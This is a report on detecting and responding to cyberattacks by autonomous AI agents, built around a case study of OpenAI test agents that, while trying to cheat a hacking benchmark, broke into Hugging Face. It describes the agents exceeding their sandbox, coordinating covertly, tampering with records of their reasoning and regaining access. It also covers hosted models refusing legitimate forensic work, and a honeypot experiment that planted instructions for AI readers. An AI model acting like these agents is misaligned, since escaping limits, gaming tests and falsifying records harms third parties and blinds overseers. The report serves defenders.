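# Reporting, disclosure and response for cyberattacks suspected to involve autonomous AI

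## AI agents as attackers, and how cyber incidents are normally handled

Incident response is the work an organisation does to detect an intrusion into its computers, stop it, repair the damage and tell the people who need to know. Until recently, the intruder was a person or a program following a person's fixed instructions. It can now also be an AI agent, an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An AI-driven incident is one in which an agent chose and carried out a substantial part of the intrusion.

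On 30 November 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published an alert, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, listing five software packages that intruders use to run agents against their targets, including ARTEX and PentAGI. CISA had by then responded to "numerous" incidents of this kind in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure. According to CISA, the agents use familiar techniques on familiar weaknesses, but they change the speed of attacks, the number of organisations one attacker can target and the variety of routes the attacker tries. That is a reason to start with how incidents are normally handled and then examine where agents make this harder.

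### From chatbot to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone wraps it in software, usually called scaffolding, that passes its output to tools, feeds the results back and lets the model pick the next step. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA describe agents in much this way in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), and add that one system may contain several sub-agents with software to coordinate them. (US federal documents of late 2026 write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI.)

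A conventional attack script stops once it has tried its list of techniques, but an agent that fails to log in can read the error message, identify the software, then write new code and try that. The law firm Alston & Bird writes in *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) that ordinary software runs predefined instructions in a predictable order, while an agent decides how to reach its objective and may choose a method that its makers neither foresaw nor authorised.

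The AI's share of the work in a cyberattack varies widely. At the low end, a person asks a chatbot to polish a fraudulent email and does everything else by hand. Further along, a person chooses the target, starts an agent, and steps in only for important decisions. The AI company Anthropic reported an espionage campaign of this kind in November 2025, in which the AI executed 80 to 90 percent of the attack, according to Alston & Bird's summary in *How AI Is Changing the Incident Response Landscape* (2026). At the far end, nobody directs the individual steps, as when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Formal scales divide this range into more levels, but real cases do not always fit a single level, since a human may supervise one stage of an intrusion closely and leave the next unsupervised.

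### Malicious use and unintended intrusion

How autonomously an agent acted does not show who, if anyone, intended the break-in. In malicious use, a person or group directs the agent at the target, as when a criminal points an agent at a bank and leaves it to act alone. In an unintended intrusion, the agent enters outside systems although neither its developer nor its user asked it to, typically because breaking in looked like a way to finish some other task.

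The unintended kind falls under what NIST, the NSA and CISA officially call a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any hostile source directed the action. This excludes attacks caused by prompt injection, such as when an attacker plants text on a web page and a company's agent reads it, obeys it as an order and attacks a third party. The company did not want the attack, but the agencies count the agent's actions as instructed because the attacker directed them, so the incident belongs with malicious use.

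Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents partly overlap. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment or moves a machine it should leave alone has caused a control incident but perhaps not a cybersecurity incident, while one that breaks into another company's server has caused both. In *AI Incident Management*, slides for a May 2026 NIST workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) make a related distinction between attacks on AI, such as the theft of a model, and harms done by or with AI, which they divide into malfunction and misuse.

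Some incidents are hard to classify. For example, a user might tell a capable agent to find out a competitor's prices, and the agent might hack the competitor to get them, even though nobody asked it to hack anything. The law firm Alston & Bird treats broad or vague instructions as a separate scenario under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking statute, which requires that a defendant acted knowingly or intentionally. A court might ask whether the intrusion was a foreseeable result of the instruction, and whether the user deliberately avoided finding out how the agent worked. As of 30 July 2026, Alston & Bird knew of no case on criminal liability for an agent's autonomous hacking. How an incident is classified can therefore depend on the exact wording of a prompt, which the hacked organisation will almost never have.

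The fullest account of an agent's conduct is the agent transcript, the AI developer's record of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and outputs. After an unintended intrusion during a developer's own test, the developer holds that record. Its system also did the damage, so the company best placed to explain the incident has legal reasons to choose its words carefully. Alston & Bird advise companies that run agents to keep prompts, permissions, approvals and tool logs because these may later show what the company intended and which risks it knew about. A company might hesitate to hand them over for the same reason.

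Malicious use leaves the evidence in different places. If the attacker rents a model over the internet, the developer has the prompts and outputs, though it may have to piece them together. In Raunak and Cihon's example of misuse, a state spreads an operation over multiple accounts with one provider. The attacker keeps the records of anything that ran on their own machines. If the attacker instead downloads an open-weight model, which its developer has released for anyone to run, the developer has no record of the attack, and the transcript exists only where the attacker left it. In every case, the affected organisation, whose systems the agent entered, has the traces left on those systems.

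### The response cycle

Most US organisations that want a reference for incident response use NIST's Special Publication 800-61. The current version, Revision 3, is *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It replaced a 2012 edition that described incident response as a cycle, from preparation through detection and recovery to a review that informed the next round of preparation. In 2012, incidents were relatively rare and teams usually finished handling one within a day or two. Recovery now often takes weeks or months, so under the revision, preparation is part of an organisation's overall risk management and teams should pass on lessons as they learn them. The basic steps are still to prepare, detect, contain, remove the threat, recover and review.

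Preparation means keeping logs and backups, writing step-by-step plans (playbooks) for likely incidents, and deciding in advance who has the authority to disconnect a system. For attacks by agents, CISA recommends rehearsed playbooks and named people authorised to carry out containment measures the organisation has already tested and approved. When an intruder moves within minutes, there is no time to get a manager's approval for a shutdown.

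Detection begins with events, which the guidance defines as anything observable that happens on a computer or network, such as a login attempt. Analysts pick out the events with bad consequences and compare them with criteria the organisation has set. If the events meet the criteria, the analysts declare an incident and the response begins. They then decide which incidents to handle first, based on factors such as how critical the affected system is, what has happened to the data, how far the intrusion has progressed and what sort of attacker seems to be behind it. Nelson and colleagues explicitly reject handling incidents in the order they arrive.

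Containing an incident means stopping it from spreading, for example by moving an infected computer to an isolated network. Some teams deliberately delay containment and steer the intruder into a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where they can watch it. Nelson and colleagues warn that the intruder may gain further access during the delay, and they recommend discussing the plan with the legal department first. The delay is riskier with an agent, because a faster intruder can do more in the same time. But watching the intruder is also how a team would collect evidence that it is an agent. The guidance says organisations may set their security tools to contain certain threats automatically and may authorise internet and cloud providers to act for them, which could ease the time pressure.

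The options for containment also differ by party. The affected organisation can shut an agent out of its own network but cannot switch it off, whereas a developer running the agent can end the process. In their October 2026 practices, NIST, the NSA and CISA therefore ask developers to build mechanisms that quickly block or terminate an agent, and to verify and strengthen their containment before letting agents resume work.

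Removal, which the guidance calls eradication, covers deleting malicious software, disabling breached accounts and fixing every weakness the intruder exploited. The usual mistake is to check only the machines that were obviously hit. Nelson and colleagues tell responders to search other potential targets too, because if they underestimate the size of an incident, it can continue unnoticed elsewhere. If agents try more ways in, as CISA reports, responders have to search more widely.

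In recovery, staff check backups for signs of compromise, restore systems from them, change passwords and monitor the restored machines. The review ends in an after-action report on the incident, the response and the lessons. All of this depends on staff having saved evidence earlier, because rebuilding a computer can destroy traces of the attack. CISA therefore tells teams to practise capturing disk images and the contents of memory.

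NIST has not settled whether this cycle is enough for AI-driven incidents. Raunak and Cihon raised the question at the workshop in May 2026. In *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, presented at the same event, Nelson (2026) listed "autonomous campaign executor" among the roles AI can play for an attacker, and asked what guidance would suit incidents in which only the attacker uses AI. Revision 3 does not assume that defenders have AI. On 2 November 2026, in *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, NIST still listed an update of SP 800-61 as future work, so the 2025 text remains current.

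AI developers have the October practices instead. These are voluntary and apply mainly to organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. According to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026), they apply especially when the models are not yet released or have reduced safeguards. The practices follow a similar cycle and add a separate final stage for reporting.

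### Who tells whom

Besides the affected organisation and the AI developer, an incident may involve authorities (regulators, police, national cybersecurity agencies), other defenders who could face the same intruder, and the public. Sometimes another company runs the agent on the developer's model, and NIST's November bulletin lists the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as still to be clarified. Nelson and colleagues point out that an outside service provider can spot an attack before its customers do, because it can compare events across all of them. An AI developer may be in a similar position when an attacker is renting its model.

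This report distinguishes between notifying, reporting, sharing and publishing. Notifying means telling the affected organisation that an agent has entered its systems. Reporting means telling an authority. Sharing means passing technical details to other defenders in confidence. These details include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a network address or a file's fingerprint, that let others find the same intruder. Publishing means telling the public. Official documents use these words less strictly.

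| Act | Who receives the information | Term in Nelson and colleagues | Heading in NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | The affected organisation | Incident notification | Coordinate with Affected Parties |
| Report | An authority | Incident notification | Notify Government |
| Share | Other defenders, in confidence | Incident information sharing | No separate heading |
| Publish | The public | Public communication | Share Information Publicly |

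NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes reporting from sharing. Reporting is a formal, one-way message that a company sends to an authority within a set time after an incident. Sharing is continuous and goes in several directions, so that everyone learns. The slides include a warning against designing a sharing scheme whose use accidentally triggers a duty to report. A company that fears triggering that duty may stop sharing. The slides also include a warning against treating a reporting mandate as a substitute for the ability to respond, since notifying a regulator does not contain an intrusion.

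### When an AI is only suspected

Under the US federal definition that Nelson and colleagues use, an incident is an occurrence that endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems without lawful authority, or that violates or threatens to violate law or security policy. This definition applies whoever or whatever the intruder is. Under the guidance, responders apply their incident criteria to the "known and assumed characteristics" of the activity and try to identify the threat actor later, during analysis. A legal duty triggered by the incident can therefore begin while AI involvement is still only suspected, and an organisation that waits for proof may miss a deadline.

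An organisation's own investigation may never prove that an autonomous AI was involved in an attack. The organisation can examine logs, network traffic, leftover files and memory, but it usually cannot see the model, the prompts or the reasoning. The law firm Alston & Bird lists these among the new kinds of evidence that traditional forensic work does not capture. Its example is an attack on an AI system that a company runs itself, where ordinary logs may show that data left its network but not why. The company could add better logging to its own system, but it cannot do so for a model that belongs to someone else.

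A developer can have the opposite problem, with a complete list of its agent's commands but little idea whose server they reached or what damage they did. It may also not have noticed the attack at all. Nelson and colleagues, who were not writing about AI, describe a similar case in which an outsider reports that one of an organisation's systems is attacking theirs. They advise taking such reports seriously, and the October practices call for developers to set up channels for receiving them. An affected organisation can use such a channel only if it knows which developer to contact, and the only trace of a suspected agent may be a rented server's address.

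## The Hugging Face intrusion: detection, response and disclosure

In July 2026, Hugging Face staff found an AI agent in the systems behind the company's platform, but did not know which model powered it or who had sent it. The agent came from OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking skills and did not realise that its models were responsible until 20 July, a week after the intrusion had ended. Both companies have since published long accounts, making this the best-documented AI-driven incident to date.

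The intrusion was unintended. OpenAI had given its agents a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit software weaknesses. Some of the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and they entered through the servers that process user-uploaded datasets.

The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Hugging Face's technical timeline, which *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes at length.

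| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | First alert at OpenAI; staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | Second alert at OpenAI; staff take a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 9 July | First agent action that Hugging Face later recovers |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
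| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, with the model still unknown |
| 19 July | Third alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The two companies realise they are investigating the same incident |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes its technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

### An alert that paged nobody

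The agents spent 9 and 10 July setting up a base on an outside server and looking around. They got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later corrected its wording about the duration to make clear that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which roughly two and a half were inside the company's infrastructure.

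Saturday 11 July was by far the busiest day, with 7,677 of the roughly 17,600 recovered actions, or 44 percent, according to daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* by the IT firm noze. OpenAI says the agents went from running code on a single Hugging Face server to having administrator control over several clusters (groups of servers managed as one) in less than 13 hours.

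Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real signals from noise in its security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits that system with flagging the compromise by linking several signals. A technical timeline followed eleven days later. According to noze's summary of it, several layers of the security system produced signals, but the alert was not rated as severe as it should have been, and the signals were not connected while the attack was running. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says instead that the system did connect the signals but failed to raise the alert to the on-call team. The two accounts disagree about how well the automated analysis worked, but in both the alert was not urgent enough to summon anyone. Consistent with both accounts, one of the fixes in the 16 July disclosure is that a high-severity signal now pages a responder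 within minutes on any day of the week.

Missing a weekend alert is an ordinary failure, but this weekend gave the agents enough time to carry out most of the intrusion. About 5,000 of the recovered actions came on Sunday and Monday, when the agents used stolen credentials to move through the internal network and reach source code. A responder paged when the first commands ran on Saturday would have had some hours to act before the agents gained administrator control.

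Raising the severity of every suspicious event would not have been a good fix either, because staff paged for each one would soon start ignoring the pages. Most of the agents' actions failed, and Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, explains that the early reconnaissance appeared as weak signals that each fell below the threshold for escalation. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, recommends detection that links activity across agents, accounts and systems so that responders do not have to judge each alert in isolation. Hugging Face already had something similar, and its experience suggests that teams need to test whether correlated signals reach a person's phone as much as they test the detection itself.

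### Containment and recovery at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's staff cut the agents' network access on Monday 13 July. They then closed the weaknesses in dataset processing, removed the agents' footholds and rebuilt the compromised servers. They also tightened the rules on what may run on the company's clusters, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

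Replacing credentials took the most work. The agents had collected passwords, keys and tokens for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging. Staff revoked and replaced the credentials they knew were affected, began a wider precautionary replacement, and advised users to replace their own access tokens. The wider replacement was sensible because the agents had encoded much of their traffic, which made it hard to identify every stolen credential. According to noze, a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found once they could decode the traffic. Replacing only the credentials found by the plain search would have left most of the stolen ones working.

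Hugging Face also rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, which are stored copies of a system in a known good state. Responders normally prefer to find and delete the malicious files. But Lee writes that the agents had scattered code from the benchmark across the systems, and responders could not tell it from real rootkits, the programs intruders use to hide their presence. Examining every suspicious file could have taken longer than replacing the machines and produced a worse result.

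Rebuilding systems can destroy evidence, so CISA's advice to practise capturing disks and memory matters more when the plan is to replace a third of them. While working to stop the intrusion, Hugging Face's staff had the unusual luck to retrieve some of the agents' own logs from the outside server that the agents had used as a base. They matched those logs to commands and checked them against records from Hugging Face's platform. This reconstruction produced the figure of about 17,600 actions, in some 6,280 clusters of related activity. The figure covers only what the company could recover, and an organisation without such logs would probably have recovered much less.

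The cross-check against platform records was also useful because OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to falsify the record of how they reached an answer. None of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its own monitors read. Still, a transcript can contain false statements, so investigators should compare it with logs that the agent could not write to.

### Hosted models refuse the forensic work

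Reading more than 17,000 events by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face's team used its own AI agents. The agents rebuilt the timeline, extracted indicators of compromise, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days.

The first attempt failed, however. The team began with hosted models, which run on their developer's servers, and the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because they contained the attacker's real commands and code. The company wrote that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models at that stage. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports from the later timeline that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused a large part of the work.

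The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. This also meant that the attack data and the stolen credentials it contained never left the company. The disclosure gives no figure for the time lost to the refusals. Since the analysis still took only hours, the delay was probably bearable for Hugging Face, which employs AI specialists and has the hardware to run a large model. A hospital or a town council would have had more trouble making the same switch during an incident.

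The filters have a purpose, since a request to explain and repair attack code reads much the same whoever sends it. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. It advised teams to choose and test a model they can run in-house before an incident happens. The Cloud Security Alliance agrees, and compares such a model to an incident-response retainer, the contract that keeps outside experts on call. Lee argues against relying on an exemption from a provider: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." The SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* warns more generally that teams should not assume their response tools will work on real attack material.

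The other remedy is for AI developers to verify defenders in advance and relax the filters for them, as OpenAI does through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme. In its 21 July statement acknowledging the intrusion, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had admitted Hugging Face and encouraged other defenders to apply. Verified access removes the main obstacle for a small organisation that cannot run a large model itself, but it has limits as a plan for emergencies. The organisation has to be admitted before the attack, its evidence still goes to an outside company, and one developer's scheme does not change another developer's filters. Hugging Face's refusals came from Anthropic's models, which OpenAI's scheme does not cover.

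Neither remedy accounts for the possibility that the company whose model analyses the logs also developed the attacking agent. If Hugging Face had sent its logs to OpenAI's models in the week of 13 July, it would have been giving evidence to the company whose agents had broken in, before either company knew they were responsible. An organisation that suspects an AI agent but cannot identify its developer therefore has some reason to analyse its logs on its own machines.

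### OpenAI's three alerts

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents before they reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw agents passing messages to one another and reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using an internal software service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

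A week later the agents' activity overloaded that service and made it unavailable. A second alert, on 5 July, led responders to evidence that agents had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and over the next day fixed the weaknesses they had found. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response were still unaware of the message board and did not see the significance of agents communicating. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the events that ended in the Hugging Face intrusion began the next day.

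The third alert came on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents. Agents had been attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, in activity that OpenAI describes as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face intrusion. While following up, responders preserved files from an outside account where agents had been storing data, and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

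Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier, but as a worried customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Preserved files and a courtesy call about credentials connected the two investigations. If OpenAI's responders had deleted the agents' stored files, making the connection might have taken much longer.

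OpenAI wrote in its 21 July statement that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate but incomplete, because none of the three alerts was about the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI found by investigating a different attack.

Some security practitioners see the episode more as a failure of incident response than as a surprise about AI. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the research firm IANS, collects several of their reactions. Jake Williams, an IANS adviser, argues that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the internal service but did not add enough monitoring to catch the next attempt, which Williams calls "nothing short of negligence". Jessica Hebenstreit, another adviser, thinks the published details make OpenAI look worse than before. OpenAI concedes that, in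 hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and it plans to centralise its incident response.

The decision of 27 June is the easier one to defend, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack things and an alert about hacking may have looked like the test working as intended. By 7 July that explanation was less plausible, because responders had found agents in control of a service that was only supposed to supply them with software packages. OpenAI had patched the particular weaknesses by then, but it treated the episode as a flaw in the service and restarted the tests. The same kind of agents found another flaw within days. IANS recommends that organisations define in advance when unexpected agent behaviour becomes an incident, with set steps to isolate the agent and investigate before restoring its access. Under such a rule, the on-call staff would not have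 had to make the decision themselves.

OpenAI's failure resembles the one at Hugging Face. Both companies had evidence of an intrusion in their systems, but it did not reach anyone who would act on it. At OpenAI, people had even read the evidence. All three of OpenAI's alerts also fell on a weekend.

OpenAI took longer to shut down the agents than one might expect, given that it controls the machines they run on. In the first hours of 20 July, responders terminated six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had set up. The same day, they blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the research environment's outbound network access. By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down the workloads it knew involved the model family mainly responsible. It then found one more version of the model, which had little traffic, and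 shut it down on 29 July.

Cleaning up was also hard. The agents active on 19 July, some of which ran on a different model and had no part in the earlier attack, found keys and code that previous agents had left in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Stolen keys left behind by a human intruder are a risk only if someone comes back for them, but in a research environment full of agents, the next agent may find them by chance. Responders therefore have to remove the agents' notes and files as well as the agents themselves, after copying the notes and files as evidence.

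### How the public account changed

In its first disclosure, on 16 July, Hugging Face said that an "autonomous agent framework" had carried out the intrusion and that it did not know which model was behind it. The company suggested either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions, but both suggestions were wrong. With the attacker still unidentified, some early coverage focused on a different issue. Fortune (2026) reported on 20 July that American guardrails had pushed Hugging Face towards a Chinese model.

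OpenAI's statement the next day named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", both running with reduced safeguards for the test. The statement was the first public disclosure that the attack had come from a developer's own evaluation. The term "pre-release" suggested that the second model might soon go on sale, and on 28 July OpenAI clarified that it was an internal research prototype never intended for public release. The same update disclosed that agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services.

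On 16 July Hugging Face was still assessing the damage. Its technical timeline of 27 July reported that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, which appeared to relate to ExploitGym and a similar benchmark. The timeline also described how the agents had used a server at the cloud company Modal. Two days later Hugging Face corrected this account, adding that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised. The agents had used an application that a Modal customer had left open to the internet. The correction mattered to Modal, which the press had by then described as another victim.

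The reported number of agents changed most. Hugging Face's timeline still referred to "the agent", in the singular. A month later, METR (2026) and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that had examined OpenAI's records, reported that roughly 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Hugging Face had reconstructed one continuous campaign from the commands, their timing and some of the agents' logs. The evidence of how many agents there were, and that they came from many separate test runs, was mainly in OpenAI's records, so Hugging Face had not been careless. An affected organisation can say with some confidence what happened to its systems, but it should be wary of stating how many attackers there were.

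OpenAI's report of 26 August also gave more detail about the damage. Agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also changed another private repository and opened a proposed change to its code, though nothing from it reached the live product. According to noze's summary of the July timeline, Hugging Face confirmed that the agents had been able to write to its code but found no unauthorised changes. The two documents give different impressions of how close the agents came to tampering with Hugging Face's software, but both may be accurate if Hugging Face was describing its code after the proposal had been closed and deleted.

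OpenAI says its agents reached the internet on 8 July. The first action Hugging Face recovered is from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, which was still the evening of 8 July in California. Joint investigations go more smoothly when both sides first convert their logs to one time zone.

Both accounts come from companies with an interest in how the incident is portrayed. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces and provide $100 million in computing power for cyber defence. The work by METR and Redwood provided a partial outside check on OpenAI's account.

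### Which steps of ordinary response changed

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) is the main attempt so far to turn the case into guidance. It draws on a first-hand account from Hugging Face's response team and on a meeting of security chiefs on 23 July, and came out four days after that meeting. Its writers wanted to publish quickly, so it appeared a month before OpenAI described its missed alerts and is stronger on the affected organisation's problems than on the developer's. Lee, who co-wrote it, advises readers to discount Lee's enthusiasm for it accordingly.

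The post-mortem calls this the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack. That is debatable, because the security company Sysdig had announced earlier in July that it had documented a fully autonomous ransomware attack.

Much of ordinary incident response still applied. According to TechTrenches, Hugging Face judged that its weaknesses were familiar ones that a capable human could also have found. The agents gained the most from a shared account that someone had mistakenly given administrator rights over several clusters. Limiting what each account can do, replacing credentials often and separating systems from one another are long-standing advice and would all have helped.

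The changes are mostly in analysis and recovery. Responders can no longer assume that everything an intruder left behind was there for a reason. Hugging Face's team had to work through logs full of agents' running commentary and pieces of benchmark code, and the Cloud Security Alliance warns of "hallucinated artifacts", traces of events that the agent made up. It advises using AI to filter these out before they reach an analyst, and rebuilding from clean images when the alternative is to reconstruct steps that may be imaginary. Such a filter can also remove real evidence, which is another reason to keep an untouched copy of the logs.

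Companies that run agents now have to prepare both for an attack by someone else's agents and for the discovery that their own have attacked a third party, as OpenAI's did. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests rehearsing both situations, along with cases where a model refuses to do forensic work or several serious breaches happen at once. For a company's own riskiest agents, it recommends blocking outbound connections by default and installing an emergency shutdown that works independently of the agent. It also tells companies to confirm that they are recording everything their agents do. Those records would be the developer's half of the evidence if one of its agents escaped.

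The post-mortem recommends decoys more strongly than most earlier guidance does. These are fake accounts, credentials and servers that no legitimate user has any reason to touch. Lee argues that agents cannot easily tell decoys from real ones, so decoys slow an agent down and give defenders one clear warning instead of hundreds of weak ones. Lee offers no measurements, and a more capable agent might learn to spot decoys. But decoys are cheap, and they produce alerts that are hard to dismiss as noise, which Hugging Face needed on 11 July.

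## How responders tell an AI agent from a human attacker

On 16 July 2026, three days after cutting off the intruder, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent system had driven the intrusion "end to end". Its defenders did not know which model was involved and had no transcript from its developer. They relied largely on behavioural signs, which are patterns in how an intruder acts that suggest an AI agent rather than a person or a fixed script. They were right, but other responders also need to know how often the same signs appear when no agent is involved.

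To identify an AI agent, responders have to rule out both a person and ordinary automation. Activity too fast for a person at a keyboard may come from a script, and activity that adapts to error messages may come from a skilled person, so responders have stronger evidence of an agent when they see both. The security company LimaCharlie describes agents as faster than humans and slower than scripts, with irregular pauses while the model generates its next step.

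### The signs in the logs

The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem lists the behaviour that convinced Hugging Face's defenders that the attacker was an AI agent. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* summarises the list, and the security company Elastic describes how some of the signs appear in logs.

The agents kept repeating actions that had already succeeded. In a log, the same command appears again seconds after it worked. A person who has just copied a password file has little reason to copy it again. According to the post-mortem, parallel copies of the agent had probably lost track of what the others had done. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a cause that needs only one agent. The scaffolding (or harness) trims old results to save space, and the model then fetches them again. But a script with careless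 retry logic also repeats actions, as do members of a criminal gang who aren't communicating with each other.

An intruder who alternates between skilled and pointless moves may be an AI agent. Elastic gives the example of a working exploit followed by a syntax error, which it attributes to an agent that has lost context. A beginner using someone else's exploit would show the same pattern, so this sign is better at distinguishing an agent from an expert than from a novice. According to iTnews, the post-mortem advises discarding malformed commands as routine agent noise. That makes sense for assessing damage, but responders who are still working out whether the intruder is an agent or a human should count those commands first.

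The logs also contained thousands of lines of incoherent, invented text. A model produces text constantly, and if the harness sends some of it to the wrong place, the target's server may record it as input. The post-mortem treats this output as specific to the July attack and as a sign of a leaking harness or a fault in running the model. A human intruder seems unlikely to produce thousands of such lines by accident, though a testing tool that sends random input might produce something similar. A well-built agent might produce none, so the absence of such text is only weak evidence that the attacker was human.

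Strange text is also weak evidence because the intruder controls it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) assumes that an adversary can write content that appears word for word in the logs, because whoever makes a request chooses its file names, search terms and browser description. A person could deliberately put machine-sounding text there. The paper warns that when an AI system analyses such logs, its report may adopt the attacker's framing or list fabricated indicators of compromise. Hugging Face used AI for its own analysis, and responders who do the same should read the original log lines behind any conclusion about who or what the intruder was.

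Some of the agents' routes made little sense for a person, such as trying to solve their benchmark on Hugging Face's own infrastructure, which they used as part of the system for controlling the intrusion. According to the post-mortem, no human would have done something so clumsy. That is a judgement by experienced people, not a measurement, and human intruders do clumsy things too. The agents' searches were better evidence because they contained names from the benchmark, which revealed what the intruder was after.

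Once responders know the attacker's goal, they can compare it with the effort the attacker put in. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 specialists in security, open-source intelligence and AI safety about detecting AI systems outside human control. The interviewees thought the most useful behavioural signals were doing far more than a task requires and applying great skill to a trivial objective. Taking over several production clusters to cheat on a test fits both descriptions. These are expert opinions, and Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed cases to validate their framework against.

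Parallel activity appears as many connections or short-lived machines working at once. Agents can easily work this way because a harness can start extra copies and give each one part of the job. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a trial in which ten human professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. One agent system, ARTEMIS, outperformed nine of the ten humans, and the researchers noted agents' advantages in systematic searching and parallel exploitation.

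Botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, are also highly parallel. In a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out that conventional automated attacks run the same playbook on every machine, whereas agents adapt at each step. A thousand connections that all try the same ten passwords suggest a botnet. If each connection acts differently depending on what its own target returned, the attacker is more likely to be an agent, or a large and unusually active team of people.

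Speed and working hours are among the weakest signs of an AI agent, though people tend to think of them first. Lee of SANS writes that an attacker that never deliberates does not pause between phases or tire of failing. On the busiest day at Hugging Face, the agents averaged more than five recorded actions a minute for 24 hours. No person types at that rate for that long, but any script could match it. The pace was also uneven, with 3,779 actions on the Thursday and 1,135 on the Friday, according to noze, so responders can't count on a steady rhythm. Weekend activity doesn't rule out humans, who know that fewer staff are watching. Bollinger and colleagues give continuous, non-human-paced activity a low detection value because it is easy to mimic.

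Elastic recommends using these signs as context alongside evidence of harm, such as stolen credentials or a server starting an unexpected program, rather than as stand-alone rules for blocking traffic. The post-mortem also acknowledges that the signs may not hold as models and harnesses improve, or when experienced people direct the agents. The list comes from a single intrusion by agents that nobody had told to be careful.

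### Decoy servers

Researchers have tried to collect better evidence with decoy servers, also called honeypots. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr and Volkov, 2024) describes an early experiment by the research group Palisade. The researchers set up deliberately vulnerable servers on ten internet addresses in various countries and hid instructions in the login banner, the output of common commands and some files. In one instruction, they asked any language model reading it to run a meaningless command. In another, they required the visitor to add the surname of the first US president.

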